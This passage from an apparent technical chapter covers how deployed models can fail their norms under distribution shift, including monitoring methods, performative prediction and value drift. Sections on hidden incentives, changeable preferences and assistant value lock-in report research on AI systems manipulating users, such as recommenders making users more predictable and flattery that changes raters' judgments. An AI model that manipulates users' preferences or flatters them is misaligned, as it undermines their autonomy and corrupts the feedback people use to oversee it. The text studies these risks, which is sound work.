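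All these guarantees depend on the population of requirements that someone has chosen. As Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out, a large collection of near-duplicates may leave out important parts of the task, and an AI system that writes requirements may share blind spots with the model under test. The theorems also assume a fixed distribution, though over requirements rather than cases. Suppose a company tests its assistant on requirements about insults, addresses and medical advice, and a year later users start asking it to make payments. The test gave requirements about payments no weight, so its results don't show whether the assistant meets them.

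Listing the kinds of thing a model must do is still worthwhile, because it is easier than predicting how often each will come up. The tester must settle on a model before drawing the requirements. If the company uses the failures to improve the model, it needs new requirements for the next test.

### A certificate after conditions change

Some norms apply only to the cases a model answers. A selective predictor answers when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise declines or passes the case to a person. The share of its answers that are right is its precision, and the share of cases it answers is its coverage. A norm might require a precision of at least 90%. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies statistical guarantees for such norms, called certificates, which are calculated from a labelled sample.

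Certifying a norm can take many labelled answers even when conditions are stable. If 5% of the answers are wrong, a developer needs 179 labelled answers for an 80% chance of certifying the 90% norm. Certifying fifty user groups separately takes 450 per group. If 9% of the answers are wrong, which is only just within the norm, it takes 13,407 per group. A shift that raises the error rate can therefore make certification impractical even if the model still meets the norm.

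The researchers then tested a prevalence shift on models that sort users' requests by what the user wants. They raised the share of out-of-scope requests, which fit none of the categories, from 6.25% in the original data to 30%. The precision of the old policy fell to 75.3%.

One repair is to reweight the old labelled examples so that out-of-scope requests have their new share, and then reset the threshold. With the exact share, this raised precision to 93.5%, but coverage (the proportion of requests the model answers) was only 45.5%. A company would normally have to estimate the share. With estimated weights, precision was 86.7%, still short of the norm, but coverage was 68.7%, so anyone monitoring only coverage would think this version was better.

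Reweighting cannot repair a concept shift. The researchers simulated one by turning some of the models' confident right answers into errors while leaving the requests unchanged. Every kind of request was as common as before, so all the weights were 1 and reweighting changed nothing. Only resetting the threshold on new labels helped. When 5% of the confident right answers became wrong, it gave a precision of 91.3% and a coverage of 51.7%. At 10%, the method never issued a certificate, which is correct because a model that gets at least a tenth of its confident answers wrong should not be certified as 90% right.

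Priye and colleagues also tested a monitor that looked for such shifts at 40 checkpoints and received labels for 5% of the traffic. When 2.5% of the confident right answers had become wrong, it raised an alarm within 2,000 probes in 11.3% of runs. Among 100 labelled answers, a shift of that size adds two or three errors, which is hard to distinguish from chance. The norm may still hold after a small shift, so not every missed shift matters. But when the norm fails, users will already have received many wrong answers by the time the evidence is clear.

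### Choosing what to watch

A failing model keeps running but gives more wrong answers. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held seven group discussions with 37 practitioners from banking, financial technology, industry and online retail. Statistics on predictions, such as the share of positive ones, came up in six discussions, statistics on inputs, such as missing values, in five, and statistics on outcomes, such as sales, in only four. Outcomes are usually closest to what a norm is about, but they arrive late and have many causes. One practitioner complained that it was hard to trace a change in business results back to a change in the model. In some systems, the model's own decisions also prevent the outcome that would show whether it was right.

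It makes sense to first list the quantities that determine whether the norm is met. If these include the right answers, as they do when the norm limits a gap in error rates, a hospital should budget for at least a few labels.

### Monitoring with a few labels

A common mistake when checking a norm repeatedly is to use an ordinary statistical test each time and ignore how the chance of a false alarm grows. If a company runs a test every week with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 93%. Monitoring needs a method that limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole period of use.

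Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, provide such a method. Risk here means average loss, which could be a violation rate. Their monitor raises an alarm only when

lower bound on the average risk since release > upper bound on the approved risk + tolerance

The bounds hold simultaneously at all times, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, which was 25% in most of the experiments.

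When there are few human labels, the method has another model label the remaining cases and uses the human labels to correct the resulting estimate. Suppose an automated judge finds violations in 3% of 10,000 conversations. In a separate sample of 500, people find violations in 4% and the judge in 2.5%. The judge's rate is 1.5 points too low in that sample, so adding 1.5 points to the original 3% gives a corrected estimate of 4.5%. The correction works even if the judge is poor, but a better judge gives narrower bounds and earlier alarms.

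The alarms were still slow. In one experiment, a small language model answered questions, and the monitor received one human-labelled and 15 unlabelled questions at each step. From step 200, the researchers sent questions too hard for the model. The average risk passed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 when the monitor used only the human labels. In another experiment, with increasingly noisy images, the risk passed the limit at step 600, and the alarm came at about step 760, compared with 800 with human labels alone. A monitor that used no labels raised no alarm during that test.

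Part of the delay comes from averaging over the whole time since release, because many months with few violations outweigh a recent rise. Suppose the violation rate in the rare-case example was 0.4% for ten months and then jumped to 4.2%. Even if the company checked every conversation, the average since release would take almost two months to pass 1%. After two years at 0.4%, it would take four and a half months. A company that cares about sudden failures should also monitor current risk. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) offers a method based on "testing by betting". The method treats each new result as a bet against the claim that the norm holds and raises an alarm when the winnings become implausibly large. It controls false alarms and, under some conditions, limits the delay.

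### Monitoring without labels

Sometimes no labels arrive in time. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, instead measure disagreement between models, as Rosenfeld and Garg's critic does. Their method, D3M, has three steps:

1. Train the model so that its last layer represents a range of plausible versions instead of a single one.
2. On held-out data from P, draw many versions and record the highest rate at which any of them disagrees with the model's own answers. Repeat this on many samples to find the normal range.
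3. In use, calculate the same figure for each batch of new cases, and raise an alarm if it is above, say, 95% of the recorded values.

When equally plausible versions of the model disagree on new cases, the training data did not settle those cases, so the model is more likely to be wrong on them. If the versions still agree on unfamiliar-looking cases, the change in the data is probably harmless. D3M also does not need the training data once the model is in use, which matters to a hospital that may not keep patient records for this purpose. Tests of D3M used medical and image data and included a task of predicting which hospital patients would die within 14 days.

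Nguyen and colleagues prove that D3M detects harmful shifts and ignores harmless ones, but their proof relies on assumptions about the shift. A pure concept shift does not change how often the versions disagree, so the absence of an alarm from this kind of monitor is weak evidence that the norm still holds.

### A change in the population or a fault in the data?

Developers should check that the data are sound before retraining a model. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave, based partly on how much each person listens. If the recorded figures drop, people may be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Or the system may have failed to match some users to their listening records and filled in zeros, in which case those users are as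 likely to stay as before. The inputs can look the same either way, but a change in the population may call for retraining, while a data fault calls for a repair.

Guessing the wrong source also distorts any estimate of how well the model performs. The researchers estimated the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged subscribers who leave with the share of leavers whom the model flags. The table shows the average error of three estimates.

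| What really happened | Assume the score is unchanged | Assume the population changed | Assume the data are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records failed to match | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When both changes happened together, each method did worse than simply assuming that nothing had changed.

They propose recreating both changes in old data with known outcomes. For example, an engineer looks up how often the matching step now fails, adds failures to the old data at the same rate, reweights the old users to resemble the present ones, and measures the model's score. Repeating the calculation without the added failures shows how much a repair would improve the score. The method generally gave better estimates than accounting for only one change, but the researchers had introduced the faults themselves and mostly assumed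 that engineers had identified them all.

They also followed the subscription model through twelve simulated weeks in which outcomes arrived 37 days late. In week 6, matching failed for many users, but fixing this would have helped little. A less obvious error in how the system recorded payment types mattered more, so it is a mistake to start with whatever has changed most. In week 8, the model's performance fell sharply as the rate at which subscribers left nearly doubled, and the method missed the drop. In week 12, refreshing outdated listening figures would have lowered the score. These tests help set priorities while outcomes are pending, but they do not replace the outcomes.

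### Does the shift matter?

Perhaps the most common mistake in monitoring is to treat every detectable change as a reason to act. With enough data, a statistical test will detect differences that are irrelevant to the norm, and staff who receive alarms about such differences every week will learn to ignore the alarms.

Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026), in *Deciding When to Decide*, test whether a decision is still good enough, instead of whether the data have changed. Suppose a city has drawn a boundary between two police districts to balance their work. If calls double everywhere, the boundary is still the best one. If calls move to one corner of the city, it may not be. The quantity to test is

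gap = E_Q[ cost of the current decision ] − lowest E_Q[ cost ] of any decision

and the alarm should sound only if the gap is above a tolerance. Their method, RADAR, first infers from the old decision how its makers weighed competing aims, such as response time against workload. It then finds the best decision for half of the new data and compares it with the current one on the other half.

In one experiment, a shop divided its shelf space between clothing, footwear and accessories, and images of products represented demand. In the harmless shift, customers bought different kinds of clothing but the same amount of clothing overall, so the best division stayed the same. In the harmful shift, the best division changed but the cost of the current one hardly changed. The table gives the share of 50 runs in which each test raised an alarm at the largest shift shown.

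| Test | Harmless shift | Harmful shift |
|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 6% | 68% |
| Change in the average image | 100% | 14% |
| Any change in the distribution of images | 100% | 66% |
| Change in the cost of the current decision | 6% | 4% |

RADAR was the only test that usually told the two apart, though it still missed about a third of the harmful shifts.

The researchers also applied RADAR to Atlanta's police zone plan, which stayed the same from December 2011 to March 2019. An ordinary test for changes in the data raised an alarm at every check, so it could not show when the plan had become inadequate. RADAR raised its first alarm in June 2016. Differences in workload between zones grew by about 18% in 2017, and the replacement plan cut the imbalance by 43%. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one case studied in hindsight and depends on the researchers' model of what the planners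 wanted. If several sets of priorities would explain the old decision equally well, RADAR may be unable to determine whether that decision is still adequate. Zheng and colleagues also warn that the absence of an alarm is inconclusive.

A company that runs a gap test should still check the norm itself, because an assistant may exceed its 1% limit in conditions where no available model could do better. The gap is then zero, but the assistant still violates the norm, so the company should restrict the assistant's use instead of looking for a better version.

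### Deciding on the response in advance

Retraining costs money, and withdrawing a popular product costs more, so a company that waits for an alarm before discussing its response will be tempted to explain the alarm away. It can avoid this by writing down the triggers before release, whatever the law requires of it. For the assistant with a 1% limit, they might look like this:

| Finding | Response |
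|---|---|
| The inputs have changed, but labelled conversations show violations well below 1% | Keep the assistant running and label more of the new kind of conversation |
| The data pipeline has a fault that affects violations | Repair it, and use a simpler fallback system until then |
| The company can no longer show that violations are below 1% | Send the doubtful kinds of request to people |
| Violations are above 1% | Restrict use at once, retrain on new examples and repeat the release tests |
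| No retrained or restricted version meets the limit | Withdraw the assistant |

The third and fourth rows differ in whether the evidence must show that the norm is broken or that it holds. Suppose the company labels 400 recent conversations and finds six violations, or 1.5%. The true rate could plausibly be from half a percent to a little over 3%. A monitor like that of Zhang and colleagues would not raise an alarm, because it requires strong evidence that the norm is broken. The safety test in HC-RLHF, which returns a model only if an upper bound on its average cost is within the limit, would reject an assistant with the same results. Requiring proof of a violation is reasonable where errors do little harm and interruptions are disruptive. For a norm on insulin doses, the hospital should have to keep showing that the limit is met.

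The company can also rehearse a failure before release by feeding the monitor a simulated shift and counting the cases that pass before the alarm. In the experiment with hard questions, the alarm came 300 steps after the shift began. The model received 16 questions a step, or about 4,800 before the alarm. If that many bad answers would be unacceptable, the company needs to label more conversations, set an earlier trigger or release the assistant to fewer users at first.

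## When using the model changes the conditions

Before release, a company can test a model against a shift with outside causes more easily than against one that the release itself will cause. When a lender uses a model to decide on loans, applicants learn what improves their chances and adjust their applications. After a video service starts recommending clips, users come to like some kinds more, and some users leave. In both cases the new distribution Q depends on which model the company releases, so nobody has data from Q beforehand.

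Such effects can be good. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, give the example of a warning system that helps drivers avoid the crashes it predicts. They also describe a harmful case, in which a model rated people with asthma as having a low risk from pneumonia. Those patients had done well because doctors treated them more aggressively. If a hospital treated them less because of the model's estimates, the estimates would stop being true. The model could meet a calibration norm on the old records and fail it once doctors acted on its estimates.

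### A distribution that depends on the model

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave these cases a common mathematical form. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ stand for the model's parameters and z for a case. In place of a single distribution P there is a map D, and when a company deploys model θ, its cases come from D(θ). The average loss after release, or performative risk, is

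PR(θ) = E_D(θ)[ ℓ(z; θ) ]

The parameters appear twice because a new model changes both the answers it gives and the cases it receives. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a two-step loop in which the developer optimises the model and its deployment then shifts the distribution.

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two goals for the developer:

- A stable model has the lowest average loss on the distribution that it produces itself. Retraining on the new data returns the same model.
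- An optimal model has the lowest performative risk, with every model judged on its own distribution.

Suppose, for example, that a service recommends θ hours of sensational video a day, and z is the number of hours a user wants. The mean of z is 1 + 0.25θ, so each additional hour recommended raises the average number of hours users want by a quarter of an hour. The loss is θ²/2 − θz. The −θz term lowers the loss when the service recommends video that users want, and the θ²/2 term raises it at an increasing rate as θ grows.

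On data with mean m, the average loss is θ²/2 − θm, which is lowest at θ = m. Retraining therefore sets θ to the mean of the latest data.

| Model | θ | Mean appetite after release | Average loss after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any recommendations | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First training | 1 | 1.25 | −0.75 |
| Second | 1.25 | 1.31 | −0.86 |
| Third | 1.31 | 1.33 | −0.88 |
| Stable model | 1.33 | 1.33 | −0.89 |
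| Optimal model | 2 | 1.5 | −1 |

The performative risk is θ²/2 − θ(1 + 0.25θ), or θ²/4 − θ, which is lowest at θ = 2. Retraining never reaches this value, and if the service started there, retraining would lower θ to 1.5. The higher setting lowers the risk only because it increases users' appetite, so "optimal" here refers to the service's loss, not to what is good for users.

The choice of loss matters more than it would with fixed data. The squared error (θ − z)²/2 differs from the loss above only by z²/2, which doesn't contain θ, so ordinary training produces the same model with either loss. But if the spread of z stays constant, the optimal model under squared error is 1.33, because the service no longer gains from raising appetites.

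### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the sensitivity of the population, meaning that changing the parameters by one unit moves the distribution by at most ε in Wasserstein distance. γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards as θ changes, and β is an upper limit on how fast the loss's slope changes with θ or z. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the video example, γ and β are both 1 and ε is 0.25, so the distance falls from 1.33 to 0.33 and then to 0.08. If each recommended hour raised appetites by 1.2 hours, retraining would give 1, 2.2, then 3.64 hours, and would keep growing without limit.

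Drusvyatskiy and Xiao (2020) showed in *Stochastic optimization with decision-dependent distributions* that standard algorithms, which update the model a little with each new sample, also reach the stable model if the data distribution reacts weakly enough to the model.

Retraining may never settle on a model when people act on a threshold. Suppose a school predicts the chance that its pupils will fail, and tutors them if the prediction is 50% or more. Tutored pupils always pass and the others always fail. If the school predicts 100%, everyone passes, so retraining lowers the prediction to 0%. Then nobody gets tutoring, everyone fails, and retraining raises the prediction back to 100%. No stable model exists in this example, which is adapted from a counterexample by Perdomo and colleagues.

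Thresholds like this are common in medicine and education, which is why Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the assumption of a weak and smooth reaction "patently false in practice". *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that even without thresholds, finding a stable model is PPAD-hard once the reaction is more than slightly too strong for retraining to converge. This means there is probably no fast general method for finding one.

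Farina and Perdomo choose at random among several models. If the school predicts 50% for half its pupils and just under 50% for the rest, half of all the pupils fail, and no single prediction would do noticeably better on the pooled results. For convex losses, their procedure finds a stable mixture however the population reacts. It needs about d · log(1/a) deployments, where d is the number of parameters and a is the permitted error. With 20 parameters and an error of 0.01, that is roughly 90 deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors. They note that a large platform may manage only a few dozen deployments a year.

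Half the pupils fail under the school's mixture, although tutoring everyone would have prevented every failure. Stability concerns the quality of predictions, so a stable model or mixture can still violate a norm about outcomes.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) applies a similar requirement to single predictions. A system should release a forecast only if it would still give the same forecast after accounting for the effect of releasing it. No forecast for the school's pupils passes this test, but the framework allows the system to release none.

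### A norm that fails on release

Suppose the video service adopts a norm that the mean appetite for sensational video must not exceed 1.2 hours a day. Before release the mean is 1, so the norm holds. The first trained model has θ = 1, which raises the mean to 1.25 and breaks the norm. The stable model raises it to 1.33 and the optimal one to 1.5.

No test on earlier data could have shown this. Every case before the release comes from D(0), where the mean is 1, and running a new model on those cases does not change what the users wanted. The data would also have looked the same if users did not react to recommendations.

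Adding the norm to training as a constraint doesn't help either. In a fixed dataset, the mean appetite is the same for every θ. Before release the constraint holds, so the multiplier λ stays at zero. After release λ rises, but the penalty λ · (mean − 1.2) is the same for every model, so training still picks the same one. *Zero-Regret Performative Prediction Under Inequality Constraints* (2023) treats the harder problem in which the data depend on the model. Anyone who knows how the mean appetite depends on θ can easily solve this example. The norm requires 1 + 0.25θ ≤ 1.2, so θ can be at most 0.8, which gives a loss of −0.64. But the service can learn the coefficient 0.25 only from outside knowledge or by trying another θ, perhaps on a small group of users.

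### Applicants who adapt

Fairness norms can also fail when people respond to the model. *Unfairness Despite Awareness* (Estornell, Das and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when applicants misreport facts about themselves to get accepted, comparing ordinary classifiers with ones trained to treat two groups more equally.

Suppose a lender's scores are spread evenly from 40 to 80 in group A and from 20 to 60 in group B. The ordinary model approves applicants who score at least 64, which is 40% of A and nobody from B. The "fair" model halves the gap in approval rates by raising the threshold to 72, so only 20% of A is approved. Then applicants learn how to raise their scores by up to 28 points.

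| Model | Gap before applicants adapt | Accepted afterwards (A, B) | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, threshold 64 | 40 points | 100%, 60% | 40 points |
| Fair, threshold 72 | 20 points | 90%, 40% | 50 points |

The fair model reduced the gap by rejecting members of A who were just above the old threshold and who can easily get accepted again. For models that use a single score, Estornell and colleagues prove under mild conditions that some range of manipulation makes the fair model less fair than the ordinary one if and only if the fair model is more selective. The reversal was also common in their experiments on several standard datasets. *Partial Fairness Awareness* (2026) restates the result without the condition about selectivity, which makes it sound too general, since a fair model that lowers its threshold need not have this problem. Keeping the fairness rule secret is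 not a simple solution, because the same paper finds that it can lead to the rejection of qualified applicants.

Using a model can change people's outcomes even if nobody misreports anything. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) studies models that return a set of possible answers, with a norm that the set must contain the right one in, say, 90% of cases. In its lending example, getting a loan changes an applicant's chance of repaying by λ (a different λ from the multiplier), and B is the highest density of applicants at any score. Moving the approval threshold shifts the distribution, in total variation, by at most L = λB times the size of the move.

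If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a loan changes the chance of repayment by 10 percentage points, L is 0.1. Moving the threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 can then lower coverage by at most one point. If five times as many applicants score near the threshold, L is 0.5 and coverage can fall by up to five points.

Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that the amount of data needed to guarantee the norm at a stable model is proportional to 1/(1 − L)². This is four times the usual amount at L = 0.5 and a hundred times at L = 0.9. When L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee the norm for every possible population unless it returns useless sets that list every answer.

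The proof compares two worlds. In one, the true chance of repayment is always slightly higher than the model's prediction, say by one percentage point, up to a maximum of 99%. In the other, it is one point lower, down to a minimum of 1%. For the same model, the two worlds are never more than two points apart, which is too little for a small sample to detect. For a larger sample, the proof uses a smaller difference. The stable prediction is still 99% in the first world and 1% in the second. This is a worst case, and a particular bank with L above 1 might face a much more manageable population.

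### Algorithms that allow for the reaction

A company can keep its norm during the rollout if it moves in small steps. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, start from a threshold that is certainly safe and loosen it gradually. Each new threshold must satisfy

measured loss + allowance for sampling error + τ · (size of the step) ≤ limit

where the loss comes from data under the current threshold and τ is a number larger than the strength of the population's reaction. With high probability, the limit then holds at every step.

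The same idea works for the video service if it sets τ to 0.3, a little above the true 0.25, ignoring sampling error. At θ = 0 the mean is 1, so the first step can be 0.2/0.3, or 0.67. The mean rises to 1.17, which leaves room for a step to 0.78 and then to 0.80, and the norm never fails. With τ at 0.2, the first step would be to θ = 1 and would break the norm immediately. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the true strength is usually unknown and suggest choosing τ from knowledge of the field, so their guarantee depends on that judgement. They tested the method on predicting credit default.

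Other algorithms measure the reaction and use it to look for the optimal model. Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems*, split the slope of the performative risk into two parts. In the video example these are

(0.75θ − 1) + (−0.25θ)

The first bracket is the slope with the data held fixed, and the second is the effect of the shift. Retraining uses only the first, so it stops at 1.33 rather than at the optimum of 2, where the two brackets sum to zero. To estimate the second bracket near θ = 1, the service could briefly deploy 0.9 and 1.1. It would find means of 1.225 and 1.275, and dividing their difference by 0.2 gives the reaction of 0.25.

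This takes two extra deployments per parameter at every step, or 40 for a model with 20 parameters, though a variant needs fewer because it reuses most of the old estimates. The method also assumes that the reaction is smooth and that the developer knows the type of distribution, for example that sales follow a Poisson distribution. In four synthetic problems, it steadily approached the best known result. A competing method that assumed a linear reaction was faster where that assumption was true but stalled in a problem where it was false. The trial deployments are a risk for a company with a norm, because trying θ = 0.9 when near the limit of 0.8 would break the norm.

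People also take time to react. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) describes loan applicants who gradually open new credit lines because the bank's model favours applicants who have them. The distribution then depends on its own previous state as well as on the current model. Suppose the average appetite for sensational video moves halfway to its final value each month. With θ = 1, the mean is 1.125 after one month, 1.19 after two and 1.22 after three, so a two-month trial would wrongly suggest that the norm was safe.

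Izzo and colleagues estimate both dependencies from recent deployments and extrapolate to the long run. Here a unit increase in θ raises the mean by 0.125 in the first month, and half of any change carries over to the next month, so the long-run effect is 0.125/(1 − 0.5), or 0.25. The method assumes that the type of distribution is known and that the population settles in the same place wherever it started. *Decision-Dependent Stochastic Optimization* (He, Bolognani and colleagues, 2025) allows more complicated dynamics, such as voters whose opinions respond to a party's platform, but its algorithm still requires a known or learned model of how the settled distribution responds to a decision.

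### Hidden incentives to change users

A recommender that must predict clicks with a certain accuracy can meet that norm by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. Krueger and colleagues studied when training produces the second result. There is an incentive for a behaviour if it would raise the score. The incentive is hidden if the learning method would not learn the behaviour even with unlimited training, and changing the method can reveal the incentive.

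In one test, a model predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so it should predict zero for each. But if its prediction for the second number exceeds 0.5, the first number stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. In another test, a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating loses the program half a point now and gains it a whole point at the next step. Training counts only the current step, so the program should defect.

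Ordinary training passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often failed. No learner's own training took future benefits into account, but selection favoured learners that were benefiting from their earlier choices. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, can also fail without this extra layer of selection. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

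As a remedy, the team moved learners between copies of the environment so that each learner's investment benefited another learner. This brought the unwanted cooperation close to normal levels in most settings, although it still reached 20% in some small populations.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Seeing an article raised a user's interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw returned more often. In 20 paired runs, population-based training reached high accuracy sooner, but users' interests drifted faster and further and the mix of users changed faster. The extra drift appeared only above 60% accuracy, and moving learners between environments did not prevent it. The possibility of drift was built into the simulation, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about real services. But the experiment shows that a new training method can increase drift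 while the measure of success stays the same. Operators concerned about drift need to track users' interests as well as accuracy.

### Preferences that a model can influence

Many norms for assistants and recommenders refer to what users want, and a model can change that too. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this with a dynamic reward Markov decision process. A standard Markov decision process describes step-by-step decisions using situations, actions and rules for how one situation leads to the next. The dynamic reward version adds a set of states of mind that a person may be in. Each state of mind has its own reward function for scoring the system's actions, and those actions can change the person's state of mind.

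In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would score this at −100 at first, but it turns him into a believer who scores it at +100. If training scores each step by Bob's preferences at the time, three steps of conspiracy theories total +100 (−100 + 100 + 100), which is higher than the score for leaving him alone. Recommenders that maximise clicks over time have nearly the same objective. Their developers write down a single reward as if preferences were static, and the way they collect the data determines which of Bob's preferences count.

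Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences protects him only if he doesn't already believe the theories. If he does, the highest-scoring policy is to keep him believing them and to pull him back if he drifts away. Scoring by initial preferences can also lead the system to push someone into a life they will hate. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would be unhappy as one, and the system would still encourage him to become one.

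Shortening the system's planning horizon helps prevent some kinds of influence, because the system gains less from changing people's minds slowly. But clickbait is rewarded immediately, and only a longer horizon includes the loss of trust it causes. Carroll and colleagues therefore compared eight notions of what an aligned system should maximise.

| Notion | What counts | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
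| Real-time reward | Preferences at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Preferences at the end | Ignores any earlier objections to the change |
| Initial reward | Preferences at the start | Can lock people in or leave them unhappy |
| Natural shifts | Preferences people would have had without the system | Cannot help them improve on that course, and may still reward influence |
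| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, provided that preferences develop as they would without the system | May allow little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The present step only | Allows clickbait and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and the system may still push people away from it |
| ParetoUD | Policies that every possible preference rates at least as highly as inaction, with no further improvement that all would accept | Often leaves inaction as the only option |

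They compare standard RLHF to the final reward, because raters judge a response after reading it. Flattery or a false air of authority can then raise the score by changing the rater's mind.

Carroll and colleagues use tiny examples with invented numbers, but one counterexample is enough to show that a notion can go wrong. They did not prove that every possible notion must fail. They also assumed that the designer knows everyone's possible preferences and how these change, so real systems are harder. The deeper difficulty is that the same mathematics can describe either manipulation or education. If the same numbers described a teacher winning over a reluctant pupil, the influence could look desirable.

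A company that wants its assistant to satisfy users therefore has to decide which influence on them is acceptable and write that into the norm. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that this can work because, even without a theory of how to do it, people manage to help friends whose wishes change. They add that the same model could describe the changing preferences of a whole society.

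## When the norm itself goes out of date

A model can be well trained, tested and monitored and still reliably follow an outdated norm, like the hospital's 5% limit on false alarms after the scan replaced the biopsy. Somebody has to notice that the reason for the norm no longer applies. This is harder with social rules, because people seldom write down the reasons and often disagree about what they are.

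An AI assistant that acts on the values people held last year may slow change in those values if people rely on it and listen to it. The extreme case is value lock-in, in which the values of one period persist long after the conditions they suited have gone.

### A model of changing values

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, built a mathematical model of this process. Every person in it has a personal assistant. The model represents values as positions in a space, where one coordinate might be the weight a person gives to privacy, and it tracks three positions:

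- E, the environment, is the set of values that would serve people best under present conditions.
- V is the set of values that a user holds.
- M is the assistant's picture of the user's values.

At each step, the assistant moves its picture part of the way towards the user's actual values:

M ← M + λ(V − M)

Here λ is the assistant's updating speed and has nothing to do with the multiplier used in training. The user's values change too:

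V ← V + w(E − V) + α(M − V) + social influence + random exploration

The number w measures how quickly the user learns from experience, and α measures how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards its picture of them. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength" but acknowledge that the term is unusual. "Influence" describes it better. Social influence pulls users towards the average of their contacts.

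Suppose the environment moves at a constant speed v, and leave out social influence and exploration. In the long run E, V and M all move at speed v, with constant gaps between them. The assistant's picture can move that fast only if λ(V − M) = v, so it trails the user by v/λ. The user can move that fast only if w(E − V) − αv/λ = v. Rearranging gives the user's lag:

E − V = (v/w)(1 + α/λ)

Tomašev and colleagues solve the corresponding differential equations and get the same lag, written as v(α + λ)/(λw).

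The table gives an example with v = 0.01, w = 0.1 and λ = 0.05. Its last two rows use two further rules from the model, with their default settings. First, people use the assistant for a share exp(−5d²) of their tasks, where d is the gap between their values and the assistant's picture of those values. Second, the assistant acts on M, and acting on values at a distance D from the environment brings a benefit of exp(−2D²).

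| | No pull (α = 0) | Strong pull (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| User's lag behind the environment | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Assistant's lag behind the user | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Assistant's lag behind the environment | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Share of tasks left to the assistant | 82% | 82% |
| Average benefit (1 is the maximum) | 0.86 | 0.42 |

The pull makes the user's lag five times as large and halves the benefit, but the assistant matches the user exactly as well as before, so someone who judges an assistant by how well it reflects their values would see nothing wrong. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. Flattery makes the trap worse in their model, because a flattering assistant seems to match the user better than it does.

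Faster updating shortens the lag. Raising λ from 0.05 to 0.5 cuts it from 0.5 to 0.14 under the strong pull. The team also proves that, under steady drift, a stronger pull always increases the total error, so no fixed positive α is best. This follows almost directly from the model's setup, because the assistant learns only from the user's past values and can only pull towards them. An assistant that knew something about new conditions and told the user could shorten the lag, but the model doesn't include that possibility.

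### Sudden change and lock-in

Values may also have to change abruptly, for example after a technological breakthrough. Suppose the environment in the example jumps once and then stays fixed. The user closes 90% of the gap in about 22 steps without any pull, but needs about 133 steps with α at 0.2.

The simulations show the same pattern in larger populations, usually of 1,000 users with values in 60 dimensions. Tomašev and colleagues measured how long average benefit took to return to 90% of its earlier level after a sudden shift. Recovery slowed as α rose, most sharply where α was above 0.25 and λ below 0.1. In a separate 150-step run, they applied an extreme shift at step 30. A population with α at 0.1 recovered quickly, while one with α at 0.5 stayed far behind and kept using its assistants heavily.

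Another of their proofs shows that the effect of any single shock eventually dies away in the basic model, so their description of the second population as trapped is too strong. At the default settings, the update rules imply that about 37% of the gap would remain in that population at the end of that run, compared with 6% in the other, and both figures would keep falling. Lock-in here is a long delay, though it could last indefinitely if new shocks kept arriving before people had recovered from the old ones.

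Two extensions make the delay worse. In one, users learn about the world partly through the assistant. If half of what they perceive comes from its picture of them, the lag in the example grows from 0.5 to 1.2. In the other, institutions respond to what people currently value, so the environment itself waits for the population. Its speed becomes

v / (1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ))

where κ is how strongly institutions follow the population. With κ at 0.1, the environment moves at half its original speed when α is 0, and at a sixth of it when α is 0.2. The user's lag in the second case is only 0.08, far below the earlier 0.5, because there is less change to keep up with. A small gap between people's values and their institutions is therefore poor evidence that either has adapted.

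One proposed remedy is an assistant whose pull weakens when the user is far from the environment and recovers later. When only α was varied, the assistant's picture stayed near the old values, and the assistant pulled the user back toward them once its pull recovered. Raising λ at the same time prevented this. But both adjustments require measuring the distance between the user's values, V, and those that suit the environment, E, so somebody has to know which values suit the new conditions.

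### Does an environment have a best set of values?

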